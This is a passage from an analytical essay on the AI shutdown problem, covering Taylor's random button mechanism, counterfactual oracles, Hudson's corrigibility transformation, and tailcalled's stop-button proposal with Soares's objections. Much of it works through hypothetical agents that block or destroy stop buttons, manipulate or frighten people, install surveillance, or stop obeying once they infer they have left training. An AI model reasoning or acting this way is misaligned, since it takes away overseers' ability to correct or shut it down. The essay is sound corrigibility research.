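Nothing affects the die, and the die affects the world only through the button. It therefore meets Woodward's requirement for an intervention. As in a trial that assigns a drug by coin toss, observing and setting then give the same answer, and we can rewrite the expected utility as

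- ε × (q × E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(pressed)]).

The factor ε multiplies every action's score equally, so it doesn't affect which action is best. An event that happens one time in a thousand can therefore give the agent the same preferences as a calculation that sets the button.

In the cases that count, pushing or guarding the button makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to do either, or to build the arm from the 2015 paper. Once the time for pressing the button has passed, the agent maximises U_S if the button is down and U_N if it is up. Before then, it maximises a mixture of the two. If q is 1/2, Taylor expects it to gather resources early and put off important decisions until it knows which function it will maximise. If q is close to 1, the result is a variant of utility indifference.

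### Why the agent obeys an ordinary press

Suppose ε is 0.001 and people push the button half the time. There are six kinds of case:

| Mechanism | Person | Button | Probability | What the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Pushes | Up | 0.0005 | U_N |
| Blocks | Does not push | Up | 0.0005 | U_N |
| Presses | Pushes | Down | 0.0005 | U_S |
| Presses | Does not push | Down | 0.0005 | U_S |
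| Does nothing | Pushes | Down | 0.499 | Nothing |
| Does nothing | Does not push | Up | 0.499 | Nothing |

Sometimes the mechanism blocks a button that nobody is pushing, or presses one that somebody is already pushing. By the no-op rule, everything then happens as it would have without the mechanism. The only difference is that the agent's utility counts these cases.

The agent obeys people because of these no-op cases. Suppose it sees someone push the button and the button go down. The mechanism almost certainly did nothing, and if so, the agent's utility is 0 whatever it does. But there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mechanism was pressing the button too. The agent's actions affect its utility only in that case, and then it does best by shutting down. If the designers had the mechanism act only when it would make a difference, an agent that saw the person push would know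 that its actions couldn't affect its utility, and it would have no reason to shut down.

Stuart Armstrong uses the same idea in *False thermodynamic miracles*. In his example, people send a 100-digit "ON" code down a wire to start a second AI. The wire runs through a noisy gas, whose molecules could, by an enormous coincidence, overwrite the code with random digits. The first AI's actions affect its utility only if this happens, so it acts as if the second AI will almost certainly not start. In reality the code nearly always gets through, and the first AI then acts as if the gas had overwritten "ON" with an identical "ON".

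One commenter worried that if such an agent found strong evidence that no coincidence had occurred, it might care only about bizarre remaining possibilities, such as a demon deceiving it, and could behave erratically. Armstrong thought this problem was solvable. It is less likely to arise with Taylor's die, because a one-in-a-thousand event is not a fantastic coincidence and a no-op case looks exactly like an ordinary one to anyone who can't see the mechanism. But if the agent learned that the mechanism had done nothing, it would no longer have a reason to obey the button.

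### Bets on whether the button works

Someone offers the agent a bet that pays 3 if the button and the person's push disagree, and costs 2 if they agree. The payments are added equally to U_N and U_S. In the cases that count, the button and the push disagree half the time. Leaving out the common factor ε, the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.5 and accepts.

In reality they disagree only if the mechanism blocks a push or presses a button nobody is pushing, which together have a probability of 0.001. The bet's true expected value is 0.001 × 3 − 0.999 × 2 = −1.995.

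With q at 1/2, the agent makes this mistake however often people push the button. If they push with probability p, the disagreement has probability p when the mechanism blocks the button and 1 − p when the mechanism presses it, and these always average to 1/2. Using the die more often would help only if the mechanism controlled the button for an absurdly large share of the time. The bet breaks even at ε = 0.4, where that share is 80 percent.

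Taylor explains that the agent acts as if the button had nothing to do with people's wishes, and that an agent with more conventional beliefs could profit from this. The mistake would also affect the first agent's ordinary plans. If it sees an engineer walking towards the button, it should expect a shutdown and bring any delicate work to a safe end, but it doesn't treat the engineer's approach as evidence that someone will press the button.

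An earlier scheme makes a similar mistake. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor formalises an idea of Chris Olah's in which the agent treats the button as independent of its own action, but uses the actual probability of a press. According to Taylor, the die gives the same result if q equals that probability. (Since q multiplies U_N, it should be the probability that the button stays up.) The agent in this scheme has four options:

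| Action | What happens to the button | Score if not pressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Stays up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Goes down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Stays up | 9 | 0 |

The only stable solution is to use a fair coin to choose between shutting down at once and making 10 paperclips. People then press the button half the time, and an agent that treats the press as independent of its action expects a score of 5 from either option. But it always scores 0, because people press the button exactly when the agent makes paperclips.

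Taylor's agent has some protection against bad bets. With q at 1/2, it refuses a bet on whether the button and the push disagree if the prize is smaller than the possible loss. This protection doesn't extend to bets on the die itself, because losses don't count when the mechanism does nothing. An agent of this kind would use a device, imagined by a commenter on Armstrong's post, that slightly improves things if the coincidence occurs and destroys the Earth if it does not.

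The stranger can also still exploit the agent, although he now has to pay occasionally. The agent accepts his earlier offer of 2 units for 1 because it gains 1 whenever the mechanism blocks the button. The stranger expects to pay out only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 for each unit he receives.

### What people do when the button fails

People who push a stop button and see nothing happen will probably try another way to stop the agent. Taylor, who thanks Eliezer Yudkowsky for this problem, imagines them using bombs. The agent's utility includes U_N when the mechanism blocks a push, so the agent has an incentive to prevent these further attempts, for example by manipulating people psychologically.

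Suppose normal operation is worth 10, or 0 if people destroy the machine after the button fails. People push the button half the time, so E[U_N | do(not pressed)] is 5. If the agent can persuade people beforehand not to destroy the machine, by giving up 1 unit of U_N, this expectation rises to 9. But the mechanism blocks a push only once in 2,000 cases, so the true expected loss from people destroying the machine is 0.005. The agent gives up 1 unit to avoid that loss, and people lose their fallback in all other cases too, including any where the button fails because of an ordinary fault.

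The incentive behind this problem comes entirely from the cases in which blocking the button changes something. In the no-op cases, nobody was pushing the button, so nobody notices that the mechanism blocked it.

An imagined setting has the same problem, because the people in the agent's calculation would also respond to a button that failed. The designers could tell people not to use bombs, but Taylor calls this "brittle and unrealistic". She attributes both of the problems she raises to the agent's strange beliefs about how the button relates to what people want. The agent has these beliefs because it ignores nearly all of the actual probability. She would prefer a form of indifference without causal counterfactuals, but doubts whether one exists.

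*Translation "counterfactual"* tries to keep the agent's predictions correct. In its example, the agent should maximise each of two rewards half the time, but the event that selects one of them now has probability 3/4. The agent keeps this correct estimate and restores the balance by maximising the other reward in a third of the cases where the event happens. With a stop button, the agent would ignore one press in three.

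### Weak indifference and sane bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that bad bets are unavoidable for a large class of agents. It considers two conditions on an agent that is supposed to be indifferent to some event, such as a press of its button, while otherwise maximising a utility function U:

- Weak indifference: if action A has higher expected utility than action B given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers A.
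- Sane pure bets: if A and B make the event equally likely, the agent prefers whichever has higher expected utility.

The proof uses a story about two countries at war, Northland and Southland. The agent wants to bet on the winner but should be indifferent to who wins. It has to send its bet by a courier, who charges a little extra for carrying a bet against the country he visits. He is also an eloquent pacifist, so the country he visits will probably surrender.

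| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane pure bets requires the agent to bet on Southland, for 0.8 instead of 0.1. But with a bet on Southland, sending him to Southland is better by 0.1 whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer sending him there. With the courier in Southland, sane pure bets favours a bet on Northland. Weak indifference then requires the agent to prefer sending him to Northland with the same bet, which is the option it started with. An agent that met both conditions would therefore have circular preferences.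 The proof also shows how to construct such a case for any utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes.

This is Simpson's paradox, as in the hospital example. A bet on Southland is worth more when the courier is in Southland, whoever wins. But his visit makes Southland likely to lose, so the bet's overall value drops from 0.8 to 0.1. Weak indifference requires the agent to ignore this change in Southland's chance of winning.

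The agent in the 2015 paper satisfies weak indifference, so it will bet at any odds that nobody presses its button. In the courier's case, setting the winner instead of conditioning on it doesn't help. An agent that sets each country to win in turn, with equal weights, scores the four options at 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. It chooses one of the two options scored at 0.5, each of which is really worth 0.1.

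The proof is valid, but a designer has less reason to want the two conditions than their names suggest. One commenter imagines an AI meant to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies with their cooperation, or release a virus that raises their intelligence and also makes them love the AI and never want to shut it down. In either case hardly anyone will press the button. The virus works sooner and so has higher expected utility, so sane pure bets requires the AI to release it. The condition compares only how likely a press is, so it applies equally whether people leave the button alone because they are satisfied or because the AI has rewritten their values.

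Weak indifference is not enough to protect the button either, as the proof's author acknowledges. The 2015 agent satisfies it and would still build the mechanical arm. The same post derives weak indifference from a more intuitive condition, that an agent should not care about the event's probability as such. This derivation assumes that for any two actions there is a third that combines the event's probability under one with the conditional utilities of the other. A given environment may have no such action.

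The commenter proposes maximising a weighted sum of E[U_N | do(not pressed)] and E[U_S | do(pressed)], which he thinks no utility function can represent. With Taylor's die, one can, because the agent's utility can depend on how the die landed. The proposal therefore has the same problem with bets. It doesn't seem to rule out the virus either. Setting the button to "not pressed" doesn't speed up the careful studies, so the virus still scores higher on U_N.

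### An oracle whose answers are sometimes erased

Armstrong and O'Rourke also use rare events that the agent cannot influence. At the concert hall described earlier, the robot gave everyone a wristband so that it could sell more drinks. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose counting drinks only for the one guest in a hundred whom the human inspector checks. The robot gains 1 for serving a checked guest who has valid identification and loses 1 for serving one who does not. For a guest who looks too young, giving a wristband used to be worth about 0.99 and is now worth −1/300, while refusing is still worth 0. The robot therefore refuses, but only by a tiny margin. If the designers also rewarded it with a tip of 0.01 per wristband, it would again give one to everyone. Taylor's formula avoids this by multiplying everything by ε, provided nobody adds another term to the utility function.

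*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the idea to oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, or to persuade its readers to release it. In the paper's "counterfactual oracle" design, a random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automated system still keeps the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. If the answer is not erased, the oracle gets 0 and its designers switch it off before people read the answer.

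For a numerical question, let F be the true value and o the oracle's answer. The reward can be −(F − o)² after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle then does best by answering E[F | erased], its expectation of F given that nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from manipulating readers, because its answer affects the reward only when nobody reads it.

This works without a causal model because of the no-op rule. After an erasure, what actually happens is also what would happen if nobody read the answer, so the automated system only has to look at the outcome. Because the erasures are random, the erased questions are a fair sample of all the questions.

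Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network's error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its error on the predictions people saw did not. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. An oracle rewarded on what happened after people read its answer could have predicted 10.5 and been right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate about the actual profit because its reward does not depend on how its answer affects that profit.

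*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) connects counterfactual oracles to ordinary machine learning. A comment on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on the advantage of selecting the training cases at random after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the selection, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the rest. This guarantee covers the questions and the oracle's answers, but not what happens once people read the answers.

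However, if real erasures happen once in a thousand questions, collecting 500 training examples takes about half a million questions. Critics of the design add that an untrained oracle might produce a dangerous message by chance during this time, and that giving it a reward of 0 for every answer people read could confuse its training. One critic suggests leaving those answers out of training. Others doubt that anyone could build an automated scorer that a very capable oracle could not manipulate.

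As with the bombs, people can cause trouble by how they react when they notice the rare event, which here is an erasure. The designers must still carry out whatever the question depends on, even though they can't read the answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, the answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. The designers also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer, which might be manipulative.

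### Imagined erasures and imagined refusals

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in its model. It chooses each answer in a "planning world", a model in which people always see a blank screen. In the real world they can read every answer, so the oracle has to predict how people behave after seeing a blank screen without ever observing it. Holtman suggests learning from earlier occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, since this told them just as little about the current one. That requires assuming which answers are uninformative, whereas real erasures would supply the data directly. Second oracles remain a problem, because people in the planning world might consult one when they see the blank screen.

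For a stop button, an imagined event has a clearer advantage over a rare real one. Taylor's mechanism makes one push in a thousand fail, possibly in an emergency, and sometimes shuts down a machine nobody wanted to stop. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) avoids both problems by giving the agent an option to refuse shutdown requests without penalty. It scores each action by how well the original goal would be achieved if the agent took that action and refused. A small bonus for accepting makes the agent accept in practice.

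In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can first make a detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1 and the bonus is 0.1. Going directly scores 10 if the agent refuses a request and 10.1 if it accepts, while the detour scores 9 or 9.1. The agent therefore goes directly and stops if it receives a request.

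However, an agent that always accepts provides no data about what happens after a refusal. Its designers would have to predict this with a model or make the agent refuse occasionally. Refusing must also actually carry no penalty. If a request comes half the time and people would destroy any machine that refused one, going directly and accepting scores only 5.1, so the agent takes the detour to disable the requests.

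## A stop button scored on what people might have wanted

Hudson's agent considers a counterfactual in which it refuses to shut down. In *Stop button*, the forum user tailcalled (2021) proposed an agent that considers counterfactuals about what people want rather than about its own response. The proposal was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that it is incredibly hard to find a consistent utility function for an agent that lets people switch it off and has no incentive to manipulate them.

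### B_s and V_f

B equals 1 if the stop button goes down and the agent shuts down soon afterwards, for instance within a minute, and 0 otherwise. V is the goal the designers originally gave the agent, including any mistakes. (B and V correspond to U_S and U_N in the 2015 model.) The letter s stands for the setting in which people try to press the button, and f for the setting in which nobody does. The agent maximises

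- U = B_s + V_f.

So the agent scores well if an attempt to stop it would succeed, and if it would achieve its goal with nobody trying to stop it. tailcalled checks whether this score would reward the usual ways of interfering with the button. Blocking the button lowers B_s and adds little to V_f, because nobody is trying to press it in the second setting. If the agent presses the button itself, it loses V_f and gains nothing in B_s, since people who wanted to press the button could have done so. Talking people into or out of pressing affects neither term, because the calculation sets what they want.

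The methods of Soares and colleagues and of Taylor condition on the button or set it. This calculation sets an earlier variable, people's wish to press the button, and leaves the button's equation in place. An agent scored with the button held at "pressed" has no incentive to keep it within people's reach. If the wish is held at "press" instead, B_s is 1 only if people can reach the button and it works. Setting the wish also helps with Taylor's problem of people turning to bombs when the button fails. In the f setting nobody has pushed a button and seen it fail, so V_f gives the agent no reason to prepare for bombs. But the setting must cover every wish to stop the agent, not just the wish to use the button.

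To compute the two terms, the agent needs a causal model of the world with a separate part that predicts what people want. tailcalled suggests one model for physics and another for people, connected only through people's bodies, so that a programmer could swap in people with different wishes. In a simple grid world, the person could be an optimiser with some random exploration, rewarded for pressing the button in one setting and penalised for it in the other. The imagined people also have to behave like real ones, because an agent trained only with people who walk straight to the button might not recognise an attempt to stop it by someone who shouts across the room.

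The post grades the two terms for a series of invented scenarios, including some with aliens who want to turn people into "babyeaters":

| Scenario | B_s | V_f |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works well, and nobody stops it | High | High |
| The agent works well, and people stop it anyway | High | High |
| People like the agent so much that they destroy the button | Low | High |
| The agent starts turning the world into paperclips, and people stop it in time | High | High |
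| The same, but some people die before the agent stops | Medium | High |
| The agent turns people into paperclips before they can stop it | Low | High |
| Aliens press the button, then conquer the Earth | High | Low |
| The agent destroys the button to keep it from the aliens | Low | High |
| The agent guards the button from the aliens, but would press it if people wanted | High | High |

The fourth row shows that the agent gets the maximum score for pursuing V, even if V is a terrible goal, as long as people can interrupt it. More surprisingly, the third row shows that an agent everybody trusts still has a reason to persuade people to keep the button.

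### Monday and Tuesday

Nate Soares, who had posted the two-branch formula as So8res seven years earlier, was not sure how the proposal would work and replied with two stories. In the first, nobody wants to stop the agent, but its prospects worsen until it expects less than 1 unit of V. A shutdown is worth 1, so it considers frightening people into pressing the button. Soares understood why it would hold back, since wishes that the agent causes do not count. In the second, the agent is building a device to kill everyone, because V happens to require it, and people are desperate to stop the agent. Soares asked why it wouldn't lock the doors and explain that their wish has ordinary causes, while its utility function concerns only wishes set by an outside intervention.

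tailcalled's answer was the no-op rule. To "counterfactually set something that is already the case" changes nothing, so if people are already trying to press the button, B_s is simply B. An agent that locks the doors on Tuesday gets B = 0, and therefore B_s = 0. It makes no difference that the wish has ordinary causes, just as it made no difference to the patient's recovery why she took the drug.

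On Monday the rule applies to the other term. Nobody is trying to press the button, so V_f is V, and B_s describes an attempt that never takes place. Suppose the agent can either leave the button where people can use it or lock it away. Locking it away prevents accidental presses and raises V from 0.8 to 0.9.

| | B_s | V_f | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, button usable | 1 (imagined) | 0.8 (actual) | 1.8 |
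| Monday, button locked away | 0 (imagined) | 0.9 (actual) | 0.9 |
| Tuesday, button usable | 1 (actual) | 0.8 (imagined) | 1.8 |
| Tuesday, button locked away | 0 (actual) | 0.9 (imagined) | 0.9 |

On Monday the agent gives up 0.1 units of actual V to keep a button working that nobody uses. Its score includes a full unit from B_s for this even though the agent isn't stopped, which tailcalled calls "perhaps counterintuitive". An agent that maximised only actual V would lock the button away.

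Adding the actual values of B and V doesn't work either. Suppose people try to stop the agent on one day in a hundred, and V is only 0.2 on a day when they succeed. Leaving the button usable then scores 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × (1 + 0.2), or about 0.80, while locking it away scores 0.9. Provoking people into pressing the button every day scores highest, at 1.2. Under U, a provoked attempt scores the same 1.8 as a quiet day, minus any points lost by provoking it.

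### Days on which nobody tries

The expected value of B_s splits in the same way as the recovery rate in the hospital:

- E[B_s] = P(attempt) × E[B | attempt] + P(no attempt) × E[B_s | no attempt]

Because of the no-op rule, the first part contains only actual shutdowns. If people try to shut the agent down on one day in a hundred, this part can contribute at most 0.01. The remaining 0.99 comes from days when nobody tries, so nearly all of the agent's reason to keep the button working comes from hypothetical shutdowns.

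An agent that could predict people well might lock the button away on exactly the days when nobody was going to use it. It would never disobey anyone, so E[B | attempt] would be 1 and the agent would be obedient "on distribution" in Carey and Everitt's sense. But E[B_s] would be only 0.01, because an attempt on any day when the button was locked away would have failed. Requiring B_s = 1 in every case amounts to their stronger condition, that the system would shut down if asked, whether or not anyone asks.

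V_f has the corresponding formula with the roles reversed:

- E[V_f] = P(no attempt) × E[V | no attempt] + P(attempt) × E[V_f | attempt]

The second part prevents the agent from gaining by influencing when people try to stop it. Suppose its project is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and it annoys people into stopping it whenever the project fails. Then E[V | no attempt] is 1, as with the mechanical arm. E[V_f] stays at 0.5, because the failed projects would have been worth 0 even if nobody had stopped the agent.

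People who want to check such an agent have the same difficulty as a hospital in which 1 percent of patients take the drug. If people tried to stop the agent 1 percent of the time and every attempt succeeded, E[B_s] could still be anything from 0.01 to 1 based on the records alone. Having staff press the button on randomly chosen days would provide more information, but it would also stop the agent when nobody wanted to stop it. Even with random presses, an employee who presses the button on instructions may behave differently from one who is frightened.

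### Holding a wish fixed over time

People's wishes can change during the day, and a single variable for "wants to press the button" doesn't capture these changes. tailcalled's method runs the model forward while constantly resetting the wish to the chosen value. This is easiest to think of as having a separate variable for the wish at each moment, all set together to that value.

On a Monday when nobody would want to stop the agent at any time, none of these settings changes anything, so V_f equals V. The two can differ even if nobody wants to stop the agent in the morning. Suppose the agent could start a noisy project at noon that would lead people to press the button at three o'clock, leaving V at 0.3. Setting only the morning's wish to "don't press" would change nothing, and people would still object in the afternoon. Holding the wish at "don't press" all day would override that objection,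 and V_f might be 0.95.

The agent therefore scores the noisy project at 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 and its ordinary work at 1.8, so it starts the project. People press the button at three o'clock, and V is 0.3 instead of 0.8.

As in the firing squad example, setting the variable cuts a causal link, in this case the link from the agent's behaviour to people's wishes. Holding the wish fixed changes nothing on a day of ordinary work. But the cut matters when the agent compares that day with one on which it behaves differently, and it always makes such comparisons when choosing an action.

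tailcalled lists this among the design's properties: the threat of the stop button does not motivate the agent. It has no reason to manipulate people, and by the same token no reason to please them. If the designers want it to avoid noisy projects, they have to write that into V.

The s setting also needs more detail, because people can try to stop an agent immediately or in an hour. A follow-up post from December 2021, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, concedes that the original definition didn't specify this. It proposes averaging B over a range of ways people might want to stop the agent, and V over ways they might not want to.

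Suppose the designers give equal weight to attempts that begin at nine, noon, three and six and continue until the agent stops. An agent that locks the button away at five gets B_s = 0.75, because the attempt at six would fail. If people actually try at three, they succeed, so B is 1. Only the three o'clock setting is then a no-op, since the other three describe attempts nobody made. So tailcalled's claim that nothing changes if people are already trying to press the button is exactly true only of a setting that matches what they do from beginning to end.

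### Surveillance, survival and who counts

*Stop button* also lists several defects. The agent would build an elaborate system to find out whether people want to stop it, because B_s is never quite certain. Someone on the way to the button might trip and die, for example. If attempts succeed 99.9 percent of the time and constant monitoring would raise this to 99.99 percent, the monitoring is worth 0.0009 to the agent, so the agent installs it if doing so lowers V by less than that. If the agent detected that someone wanted to press the button, it would press it for them. tailcalled didn't consider this a terrible problem but would have preferred an agent "less obsessed with the button".

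The agent also has a reason to keep people alive, since the dead cannot try to stop it. This reason applies equally to people in a condition worse than death.

The designers have to decide whose wishes count. Taken literally, "no human tries to press the button" means that all of humanity agrees to let the agent run. They could instead name one person. They could also count whoever is nearby, but then it is unclear what should happen when nobody is there. tailcalled did not know the best answer, and also admits that the agent has no incentive to make sure its plans stop when it stops.

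A commenter also worried about mistakes. If the agent sees what looks like a press but the camera image might be fake, and V is large compared with B, it has a reason to disable anything that could shut it down before it is sure. tailcalled agreed that the designers would have to weigh the harm of stopping wrongly against the harm of carrying on wrongly. The commenter replied that the proposal is progress only if "a person wants to press the button" is easier to specify than other things people want. That seems plausible, since pressing a button is a concrete act, but specifying it becomes difficult in the table's alien scenarios. In one, the aliens alter people's brains so that they want to press the button. The agent then presses it, and the post grades both terms as high.

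### Would the agent provoke people to find out which setting is in force?

tailcalled's post also describes a way to train a neural network to behave as if it calculated both terms itself. In each training run, a simulator makes people either want to stop the agent or not want to. Training rewards B in the first kind of run and V in the second. The resulting policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations, is not given the kind of run and has to infer it from what people do.

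Soares saw a danger in the agent's strong incentive to learn which setting is in force, since it can ignore the button in an f run. The agent could frighten people and watch how they react. If they calmly carried on, it could conclude that something must be controlling their wishes.

The no-op rule explains why frightening people would be a useful test for the agent. An intervention that sets people's wishes to what they would have been anyway changes nothing. People around a well-behaved agent already don't want to press the button, so the agent can't tell whether an intervention is keeping them from wanting to. It can find out by giving them a reason to press the button and seeing whether they ignore that reason.

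Soares made this precise by describing what the agent would have to believe. In his first reconstruction, the people in front of the agent either share its goal or don't, but a coin toss decides whether they act as if they do. The force that makes them do so is obvious if the coin contradicts their real wishes and undetectable otherwise. tailcalled rejected this picture because the proposal contained no real wishes underneath the imposed ones. Soares then restated the objection as a policy that should do well in training: the agent wakes up, scares the humans, and maximises B if they try to press the button or V if they don't.

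With the earlier numbers and a penalty of 0.02 for frightening people, keeping the button usable scores 1.8. The frightening policy scores 1.88 if people who are going to want a shutdown always want it from the start. It gets B = 1 in the s runs. In the f runs, it locks the button away after the test and gets 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88.

tailcalled's defence was that people's wishes can change partway through a run. A sentence in the post had said this badly, and the correction made clear that some runs should begin with people who do not want to stop the agent and switch later to people who do. A test at the start then proves little. If half of the s runs switch late, the frightening policy locks the button away in all of those, B_s falls to 0.5, and the total is 1.38.

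| | All attempts begin at once | Half begin later |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the button usable | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Frighten people, lock the button away if they do nothing | 1.88 | 1.38 |

The test is no longer worthwhile once more than 8 percent of the s runs switch late. So the objection holds against the training scheme as first stated, but a fairly small change answers it, at least for an agent with only these two options.

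The change raised a new question about which wish decides the agent's utility. Soares's next reconstruction had two coins. The first controls people's wishes until the second takes over at an unknown time, and only the second determines whether the agent should maximise B or V. He supposed that the probability of the second toss still being to come halves every year. If people want to stop the agent on its third day, there is less than a 1 percent chance that the second coin has landed. Their wish is almost no evidence about what the agent should do, so the agent resists. After twenty years, the chance that the toss is still to come is about one in a million, and the agent acts on people's wishes.

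To avoid this, tailcalled redefined the settings. The s setting now covers every history in which someone tries to press the button at some point, and f covers only those in which nobody ever tries. A single attempt, however early, then proves that the agent is in an s run.

Soares replied that the agent would still want to learn the answer quickly, and would pick up a human and scare them. If an s run only allows people to want a shutdown, scaring them would bring out that wish sooner. tailcalled thought that frightened people would be more likely to hide their intentions, and that an agent in a hurry would do better to put the button within easy reach, since people who want to press a button and can do so will press it without encouragement. This seems right about threats, but tailcalled conceded that subtler tricks might work, such as behaving pleasantly while pretending that the button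 was about to become inaccessible.

In the last version, chance determines the whole course of people's desire to stop the agent, independently of anything the agent does. The agent's utility is B if that desire ever passes a fixed threshold, and V otherwise. Soares could not break this version in thirty seconds, which he counted as progress. This time tailcalled objected that with endless coin tosses, people would almost certainly want to press the button at some time, so the agent would conclude that it should stop and press the button at once. If the chance were 1 percent a day, for example, the cumulative probability would reach 97 percent within a year. But this is a problem only if the wishes are generated that way. The designers could instead give half the weight to histories in which the desire never passes the threshold, which Soares's summary allows.

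### Scoring policies and scoring actions

A commenter pointed out another way the button could disappear. Once the agent is confident that people do not want to stop it, it has no more use for the button and may destroy it. tailcalled replied that this depends on whether the designers apply the utility function to whole policies or to single actions. If they apply it to single actions, the agent would no longer behave as if it were unsure which setting was in force, and would "always prepare for both scenarios".

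Suppose that in every s run in training, people try to press the button within the first week. After a quiet week, an agent with the best policy knows that it is in an f run. It then locks the button away, because this makes V 0.9 instead of 0.8. Doing so does not lower its policy's B_s, because people in the s runs have already pressed the button by then.

At each moment, an agent that scores actions works out afresh what would happen, starting from the current state of the world, if people tried to press the button from then on and if they didn't. The quiet week doesn't affect the weights. Leaving the button usable scores 1.8 and locking it away scores 0.9, as in the table for Monday, so that table describes an agent of this second kind.

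The difference between scoring policies and scoring actions resembles the difference in So8res's formula between averaging over the coin and keeping the actual coin. Scoring policies averages over whole runs, as an ordinary intervention does, while scoring actions keeps everything that has happened so far and changes only people's wishes from now on, as a counterfactual does.

Scoring actions has its own drawback, because the scale of V can determine whether the agent stops on Tuesday. Suppose the button only sends the agent a signal, and the agent still has to shut itself down. The signal has arrived, the minute is nearly over, and stopping now would leave V at 0.2. If the agent stops, it gets B_s = 1 and V_f = 0.2, or 1.2 in total. If it carries on, B_s is 0, but V_f is 0.8 because it is computed as if people had just changed their minds. So the agent stops. With V measured on a scale ten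 times as large, the totals would be 3 and 8, and it would carry on. The best policy, "stop on a signal, otherwise continue", gets all of B_s and all of V_f on any scale, because in training a signal comes only in s runs.

So an agent scored on its policy handles a press well but may discard the button after a long quiet period. If it is scored on its actions instead, it keeps the button but may ignore a press. tailcalled noticed similarly that an agent rewarded moment by moment would tend not to respect past attempts to stop it, and hoped for a hybrid with the advantages of both approaches. Commenters sketched a few formulas for such a hybrid but didn't settle on one.

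### From the simulator to real people

Real people differ from both kinds that the simulator produces, because their wish to stop the agent depends on what it does. That dependence never occurred in training. Soares imagined the agent looking for the intervention, the "counterfactual winds", finding none, and concluding that it has left training. Its utility function doesn't cover this case, so it might prevent people from shutting it down while it waits for an intervention to begin.

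tailcalled argued that training would not produce an agent that thinks this way. There are three policies that would keep an agent from locking people out of its lair in the s runs. It could never build a lock, it could leave the lock open whenever people want to stop it, or it could detect interventions and lock the door when it finds none. The third requires the agent to tell an imposed wish from a natural one, and it has only its observations to go by. Some training runs will happen to impose the wish just after the agent has done something objectionable. In those runs the wish looks natural, and the training still penalises a locked door. Nor would the agent learn to frighten people, because in the simulator frightening them never changes what they want, and training reinforces only what improves the score.

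Soares answered that abilities learned for one purpose serve others. Humans invented condoms because they were good at solving problems in general, liked sex and disliked responsibility, even though evolution did not directly reward an invention that reduces the number of a person's descendants. Similarly, an agent that learns to investigate its surroundings because this helps it make paperclips will also investigate why people's wishes alone break the usual laws of its world. In reply, tailcalled doubted that the anomaly would cause problems for a neural network. If every training run violates a generalisation in the same place, the network can learn an exception, as most people do.

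Over the next day tailcalled withdrew the suggestion that a situation is familiar as long as training makes it reasonably probable. A method can work for nearly all sequences of data and fail badly on the most probable one. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the single most likely sequence of thirty tosses is thirty heads, but someone who estimates the coin's bias from that sequence will conclude that it always lands heads.

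The follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, credits Soares with a strong objection to using the approach for anything beyond a stop button. Its example is an agent that orders food for a meetup. In each training run, the simulator secretly selects a dish, people say at random times that they want it, and the agent is rewarded for serving it. The agent listens to people because what they say is evidence of which dish was selected. At a real meetup, the agent suggests meat and someone immediately objects. One such objection could be a coincidence, but several are better explained by people reacting to the agent's suggestions. Their remarks are then no longer evidence of which dish was selected, so the agent has no reason to respect them.

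Training does little to prevent this, because long strings of coincidences are rare. Suppose that in the simulator an objection directly follows a suggestion one time in ten, by chance. Five in a row then happen once in 100,000 runs. An agent that stops listening to people after five such objections loses at most 0.001 percent of the reward available in training. But people at real meetups do react to suggestions, so the agent could stop listening at almost every one.

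tailcalled maintained that the stop button itself is safe from this, since the agent shuts down at the first attempt and no series of coincidences can build up. That seems too optimistic for an agent that works among people for months. Long before anyone reaches for the button, they will have praised some of its actions and complained about others, and it can learn from this that their opinion of it depends on what it does. The defence works better for an agent that has little contact with people before they decide to stop it.

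The post considers training the agent for the worst case instead of the average, but the worst cases are likely to be extreme and unhelpful. It also considers making the imagined wishes more realistic by timing them as real people would, but this would let the agent influence the timing, which tailcalled described as "an absolute no-go".

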